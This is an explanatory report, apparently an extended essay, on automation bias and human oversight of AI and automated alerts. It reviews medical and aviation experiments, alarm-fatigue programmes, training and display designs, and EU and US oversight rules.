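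Sánchez suggests that AI may have helped more in some tasks than in others because its output is easier to check in those tasks. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a colonoscopy trial, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 per cent. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on a screen, but a written diagnosis has no such spot. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because nobody has varied the difficulty of checking while holding everything else constant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people deferred more to AI output when it was harder to verify.

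How long a check takes also affects whether people do it. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to diagnose a patient alone and nine to check an AI system's diagnosis. Careful checking then saves only a minute, so a hospital that adopted the system to save time will save more only if its doctors check less.

The reasons in a written answer come from the same system as the answer, so they are not an independent check, though they may feel like one. If the system has misread a blood result, its explanation will probably repeat the misreading rather than reveal it. A cited passage is better evidence because its text exists independently of the system, but the system still chose which passages to show.

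Omissions are even harder to notice than errors such as a wrong drug, because the doctor has to think of the missing item independently. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared the advice of 20 language models and four medical AI tools with lists of actions that specialists had rated, using 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. More than 80 per cent of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

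Written advice has one advantage over an alarm because it can include reasons for the reader to check. If it mentions a symptom the patient never had, someone who knows the patient can spot the error immediately. This helps only when the error is visible in the text and the reader has the facts needed to recognise it.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an unverified AI claim had nearly led to action. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and AI was then used to put the finding into the standard report format. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the source and found the mistake. The account rests on unnamed sources, so its details may be wrong or incomplete.

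If the account is accurate, the second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo but made the claim look like a standard report. Readers may reasonably assume that someone has assessed the evidence behind such a report. The barcode scan in the San Francisco overdose gave similar false reassurance.

People also stopped the operation, by going back to the original source. That was a real cross-check, whereas rereading the report would have given them no new information. The case supports human review and shows how late it can come. It can't show how often such reviews succeed, because a claim that nobody re-examined might never have become a news story.

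### Do the two together beat the better of the two?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better.

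One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell which advice to accept. A person who is much worse than the AI has less to add and is more likely to reject good advice. The average covers many kinds of task and older AI systems, so it doesn't predict what will happen in a particular clinic.

Medical trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Chanda's physicians reached 83 per cent with AI advice, while the AI alone reached about 87.5 per cent on the same cases.

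In a newer trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for six cases each, with GPT-5.4 available for some of them. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They did not use the chatbot much, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case in the cases where they used it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

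Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the original plans or the chatbot's advice. The physicians' plans and the chatbot's advice each included useful steps that the other missed. This may not apply to alerts, because a treatment plan can include suggestions from both physician and chatbot, whereas a crew has to either shut down the engine or leave it running.

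The order in which the person and the AI give their opinions might also matter. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared a workflow in which the AI gave the first opinion with one in which it gave the second. Bokov and colleagues report that both workflows did better than conventional resources, but that people working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. Seeing the advice second does not guarantee that people will judge it well, since Chanda's physicians had also committed to an answer first. In the experiment with pathologists, some people also gave up a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

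### Wrong overrides cost more as the machine improves

Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 recommendations from an AI system, catches half of the wrong ones and overrides 5 per cent of the correct ones. Each caught error turns a wrong decision into a right one, and each wrong override does the opposite.

| AI accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers wrongly overridden | Net change in correct decisions |
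|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | +120 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 95% | 50 | 95 | −45 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | −89 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override, so above an accuracy of about 91 per cent the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. At 99 per cent, this reviewer would reduce errors overall only if they wrongly overrode fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.

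In the table, every error counts as equally harmful. If an uncaught AI error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the break-even point rises to about 99 per cent. In a case like the reported Chinese ship incident, a needless second look does little harm and a false report might start a fight, so review can be worthwhile even when the system is almost always right. Review may not be worthwhile when the choice is between two treatments of similar risk.

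The reviewer's skill is also likely to change. As an AI system improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets little practice at catching them. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the decline. But if using AI caused it, people may become worse at catching an AI system's errors the longer they work with it.

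## Which rules, training and designs improve the response?

Whether people catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on which rule their organisation has them follow, how it trains them and how it displays alerts. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but they have often counted only how many times people followed wrong advice. By that measure, a remedy that made people reject every alert would look completely successful. A fair test also counts how often people reject correct alerts.

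### Five kinds of rule

An organisation can tell staff to obey an alert at once, to confirm it with a second source or to get a second person's agreement. It can also have the system block an action until someone justifies it, or leave the decision to the operator.

| Rule | When it suits | Error it tends to cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | A needless response does little harm, and there is no time to check | Following false alerts | Airline crews must follow a collision advisory even if a controller disagrees |
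| Confirm with a second source | The second source has different causes of error and reports in time | Responding too late | American officers compare satellite data with radar before they treat an attack as confirmed |
| Require a second person | Both people judge separately, and either can refuse | Relying on the other person's check | A nurse gave a boy 38½ tablets after a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order |
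| Block until justified | The blocked action is nearly always wrong, and exceptions are quick to arrange | Delaying the exceptions | A near-compulsory stop on a pair of drugs delayed urgent treatment for four patients |
| Leave to discretion | Operators know something the system does not, and learn how their overrides turned out | Errors in either direction, depending on habit | Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss kidney alerts |

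One alert may need different rules for different responses. Staff can start an easily reversed response before checking the alert, but they should confirm the danger before doing something they cannot undo. An organisation can also set different rules for obeying an alert and overriding it. Under the symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island, operators leave the emergency pumps running at first and may stop them only when instrument readings meet written conditions.

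Companies have begun to apply the second-person rule to AI. Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted software changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the two opinions combine. Suppose a face-recognition system proposes matches, and one reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both have to agree, they accept 81 per cent of the true matches and 4 per cent of the false ones. If one acceptance is enough, the figures are 99 and 36 per cent. Requiring two approvals prevents most wrong acceptances but loses some correct ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figures remain at 90 and 20 per cent.

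### Two people at one screen

Skitka's group used the simulated flight task to test whether having a partner helps. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking task and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and the map while working through multiplication problems. The researchers told both partners that they were responsible for monitoring.

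Skitka reports no significant difference between the pairs and the students who worked alone, in either the events they missed or the false directives they obeyed. On average, the crews obeyed 54 per cent of the false directives. If two partners had each checked independently, and either could have stopped the response, a pair would have obeyed about 29 per cent.

The partners shared a screen and saw the same directive at the same moment, so they were not independent. Each could also assume that the other was checking. The result is therefore poor evidence about a second person who examines the case separately and has nothing else to do. It is relevant to many control rooms and cockpits, where the second person also has other work. A related NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but did not compare them with pilots working alone.

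### Warnings about failure, and experience of it

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learnt that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another learnt that they had to. The third group also had to check, but first learnt that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and how this leads to omission and commission errors. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

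The group that learnt about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.31 for the group that was only required to check and 3.84 for the group that was allowed to check. The prompt on the screen made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a silent aid doesn't remind people that there is something to check, as a false directive does.

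*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained students obeyed 43 per cent of the false directives.

Skitka's report does not show whether the training also made students ignore correct directives. Trained crews made about 1.25 fewer commission errors on average than crews given the usual instructions. If both kinds of error were equally serious, wrongly ignoring one or two more correct directives per crew would have cancelled that benefit. That would be a small share of the correct directives, since the aid handled 88 events correctly in the earlier experiment with the same task.

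People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. Elin Bahner and her colleagues in Berlin tested this in 2008 with 24 people using the life-support simulation. They warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only half encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But the experience did not fully protect them. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of all participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

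*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment on a different failure, in which the aid did not announce a fault. For half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training. All the students then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that missed two more faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis. The analysis covered 23 students.

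| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The students who had seen the aid miss faults were much better at noticing the next miss, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. They had learnt not to rely on the aid to report every fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. The groups were too small to give precise percentages, but other results point the same way. In a later experiment, 45 people returned a week after their training, and those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Trainers therefore need to demonstrate each kind of failure that operators might face.

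The other group seems to have learned the same lesson from the first missed fault during the test, since the difference had nearly disappeared by the second. Experience at work can therefore replace training, but only if operators find out about the failure and it does no lasting harm, and a simulator provides both conditions.

In a busy job, training of this kind would also take attention away from other tasks. The students who had seen misses opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent. This drawback may be smaller when people check a diagnosis that is already on the screen. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that the students who became more thorough after seeing the aid fail early did not take measurably longer over their checks. The researchers did not measure whether these students rejected correct diagnoses more often.

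Showing operators an aid's failures during training may make them trust it too little. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen a system make mistakes later rejected its advice even though it outperformed them. If an aid fails in one of every five training cases but only once in a thousand in real use, operators may also underrate it. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling operators the real failure rate and by including cases where the aid is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

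### Accountable for what?

In Mosier's simulator study, making airline pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. But in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students told in advance that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Making students accountable for response speed or for the tracking task did not have the same benefit.

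One plausible reason for the difference is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, so a reminder from an experimenter adds little, while the students normally faced no consequences. The students' result also shows that people concentrate on whatever they have to justify. A hospital that judges radiologists by how many scans they read per hour can't expect this accountability for speed to make them check more carefully.

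A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested 52 students on identifying friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Identification errors can include both firing on a friend and failing to recognise an enemy, so this measure is better than counting how often people followed wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether accountability changed the balance between these two kinds of error.

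Workplaces often hold people accountable only after something has gone wrong. If a hospital investigates every override that harms a patient but never investigates harm from obeying a wrong alert, its doctors have a reason to obey even when they have good evidence that an alert is wrong. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well, would give them less reason to favour either error.

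### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A binary alarm sounds the same whether a reading is just over the threshold or far beyond it. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested colour and speech versions in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and found that they could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

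Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared likelihood alarms with binary ones while participants did a second task. With likelihood alarms, participants complied with alarms more often and did better at both tasks. When they could also check the alarms against raw data, their responses improved with both systems, but checking worsened performance on the second task only for those with the binary alarm. Because the study measured performance as well as compliance, it gives better evidence of a real benefit than a count of one kind of error would.

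The benefit does not appear in every experiment. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

A graded alarm could even do harm. Suppose the gas detector's 1,098 alerts divide into 150 red ones, of which 80 are true, and 948 amber ones, of which 19 are true. An amber alert then means a 2 per cent chance of a leak. If a missed leak is 100 times as harmful as a needless evacuation, the staff should still leave, because evacuating is justified when the chance of a leak is above about 1 per cent. But they may learn that amber hardly ever means a leak, and stay. Ignoring the amber alerts would avoid 929 needless evacuations but miss 19 leaks, a net harm equal to that of 971 needless evacuations.

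Graded alerts are more useful when each level has its own response. For example, staff could evacuate at once on red, and read the pressure gauge on amber if there is time. Without different responses, people can use the extra level only to judge which alerts they are most likely to get away with ignoring.

### Fewer alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue by cutting the number of alarms. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe a heart unit at Boston Medical Center where audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week. The unit had silenced many low-level warnings that reset themselves and turned some of the important ones into alarms that a nurse had to attend to. Dandoy and colleagues (2014) report that a transplant unit at a children's hospital in Cincinnati cut its median number of daily alarms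 per patient from 180 to 40. Staff set alarm limits to suit each child, changed the electrodes daily and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it.

These programmes show that a hospital can remove most of its alarms. They give weaker evidence that nurses then respond better to the remaining alarms, or that no patient is worse off, because both compared an earlier period with a later one and harmful misses are too rare for one unit to measure.

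Some ways of reducing false alarms also remove true ones. In the recovery-room trial of oxygen limits, the lower limit also removed more than half of the true alarms. Replacing a worn electrode removes a cause of false alarms without moving the threshold, and can even reveal dangers that a poor signal would have hidden. A hospital should therefore start with such repairs, and test any change of limits against recordings in which reviewers have already identified the true emergencies.

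### Deciding before the advice appears

People can compare advice with their own opinion more easily if they have formed one first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In one version, people made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation.

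People liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may least help those most inclined to accept advice without thought.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Counting only how often they accepted wrong advice would have hidden this drawback. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to a judgement seems to have made them more attached to it, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Recording their findings first did not lengthen the task.

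Küper's dermatologists and Chanda's physicians also answered before seeing the AI's advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists rarely switched, while the physicians usually did. Answering first is therefore only one influence on whether people accept advice. It helps mainly where people accept too much, and it could make matters worse for experts who already reject too much.

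Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that, at a later stage, interrupt unthinking acceptance of a recommendation. A "reflection machine" prompts users with questions about their reasons for a decision, and a "defeater" presents a reason to doubt the recommendation. In principle, a reflection machine could also question someone who rejects good advice, whereas a tool that only raises doubts pushes people towards rejection. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) recommends that doctors explicitly confirm AI results before these enter a patient's record, and that designers make it easy to disagree. A confirmation box is weak protection on its own, judging by the students who saw "Verify" beside every directive and checked no better.

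Designers can also present evidence and leave the choice of action to the person. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions, in which all the aids improved performance when they were right. When they were wrong, accuracy fell most with aids that recommended a specific best option. An aid that only organises information may therefore be safer where recommendations would often be wrong, although it leaves people more work where they would be right.

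An aid that acts by itself does not always make people careless. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, participants who had a fixed period to veto an aid's automatic repair spent more time checking its diagnoses than those who had to carry out the repairs themselves. They may have checked more because they knew the aid would act without them, or because the fixed period gave them time. Manzey and colleagues point out that the groups differed in time pressure and practice, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

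### An alert that reduces needless intervention

Most of these designs are meant to make people intervene more readily, but *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), from Coventry University, describes an alert that made them intervene less. People supervised automated vehicles remotely and decided when to take over. If a vehicle stopped, a timer showed how long it had been stationary, and the visual alert appeared after 10 seconds. The researchers sometimes removed the alert, expecting people to miss more vehicles that needed help, but people were more likely to intervene without it.

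The researchers think the alert reassured people that waiting was acceptable. A remote driver who sees a stationary vehicle and no message may feel pressure to act, even if the vehicle is only waiting for a pedestrian. A display that shows what the system has detected can relieve that pressure. But false reassurance is dangerous, as with the valve light at Three Mile Island, so tests of such a display need to include some vehicles that really are stuck.

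### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. It does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good output. Awareness is a reasonable aim because learning about the bias reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment, though it did not reduce omission errors.

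The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. European or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

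The rule requires two reviewers to work separately, unlike the partners in Skitka's experiment, who shared a screen. But the reviewers will still not be fully independent, because the system selects faces that look alike, and a close resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. To benefit from the rule, an organisation would have to keep the first reviewer's answer from the second, and preferably give both some evidence other than the photograph.

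These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems considered high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

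American law approaches medical advice by asking whether a professional can review it. A 2016 act exempts some software that advises health professionals from the rules for medical devices. In its current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA (2026)) explains the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a tracing of the heart.
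- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A bedside monitor that detects abnormal heart rhythms fails the first condition, so it remains a medical device. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment may be exempt from the device rules.

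FDA's guidance treats urgent advice more strictly. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt from enforcement of the device rules, but software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours is not. A commentary in the National Law Review says that FDA has removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, although at least one such passage remains. FDA now also considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth condition. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the American law firm AGG, concludes that software for time-critical decisions is still a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds no fundamental change in FDA's approach.

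It makes sense to link urgency to the ability to review, because someone with seconds to act can't examine the basis for a recommendation. But enough time does not ensure a good review. The physicians in Chanda's study often gave up correct answers when the AI's wrong advice seemed well supported. The fourth condition also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors seldom read the reasons provided.

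### Can people do what oversight rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concludes that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it.

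Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it. For alerts, this would mean testing operators with a mixture of true and false alerts before relying on the operators as a safeguard.

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator may become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although their training and instruments had pointed them towards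 the wrong danger.

The Straits Times article makes a similar point about AI, citing a Volvo experiment in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road. If so many people fail in the same way, blaming individuals will do little to prevent the next crash. Outside observers may also blame someone who was right to trust a far more capable system, because they overestimate how much that person could have contributed.

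Jovchevski and colleagues suggest how to decide when blame is fair. In their view, someone who follows a machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence may be negligent. They are more troubled by someone who knows of the evidence and defers to the machine anyway, because that person has given up their own judgement. When an organisation's unreasonable workload causes errors, however, they do not count those errors as automation bias. By this standard, a person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour may be the victim of an unreasonable workload. The distinction between not looking and deferring is harder to apply to the students in the life-support simulation who opened every reading but did not take in what they saw.

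In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share many of Green's doubts about human review but reply that people in these systems do more than correct errors. A person can explain a decision to someone it affects, treat them with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. Someone who is poor at spotting errors may still be able to do these things. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs a person is there to do and to provide the conditions for doing it.

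This reply is strongest for decisions about benefits, jobs or prison, where a person has a claim to be heard. It is weaker for a collision warning or a reactor fault, where the operator is there mainly to prevent harm. If tests show that an operator makes the result worse, the argument for keeping the operator has to rest on rare emergencies that the tests did not include. Such emergencies do happen, as when the moon rose over Thule, but an operator needs time and information to recognise what is wrong before they can help.

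In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion, arguing that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Democracies contain officials' mistakes through measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny, rather than relying on officials to be wise. The same approach could make human review of AI more dependable without expecting more of any individual reviewer.

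Experiments on remedies have had mixed results. People who had seen an aid fail to signal a fault noticed the next such failure far more often, so human oversight can improve. But they were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis from the aid. It is reasonable to ask an organisation that wants credit for keeping a person in the loop to show which of the system's failures that person catches and how many of its correct alerts they reject.
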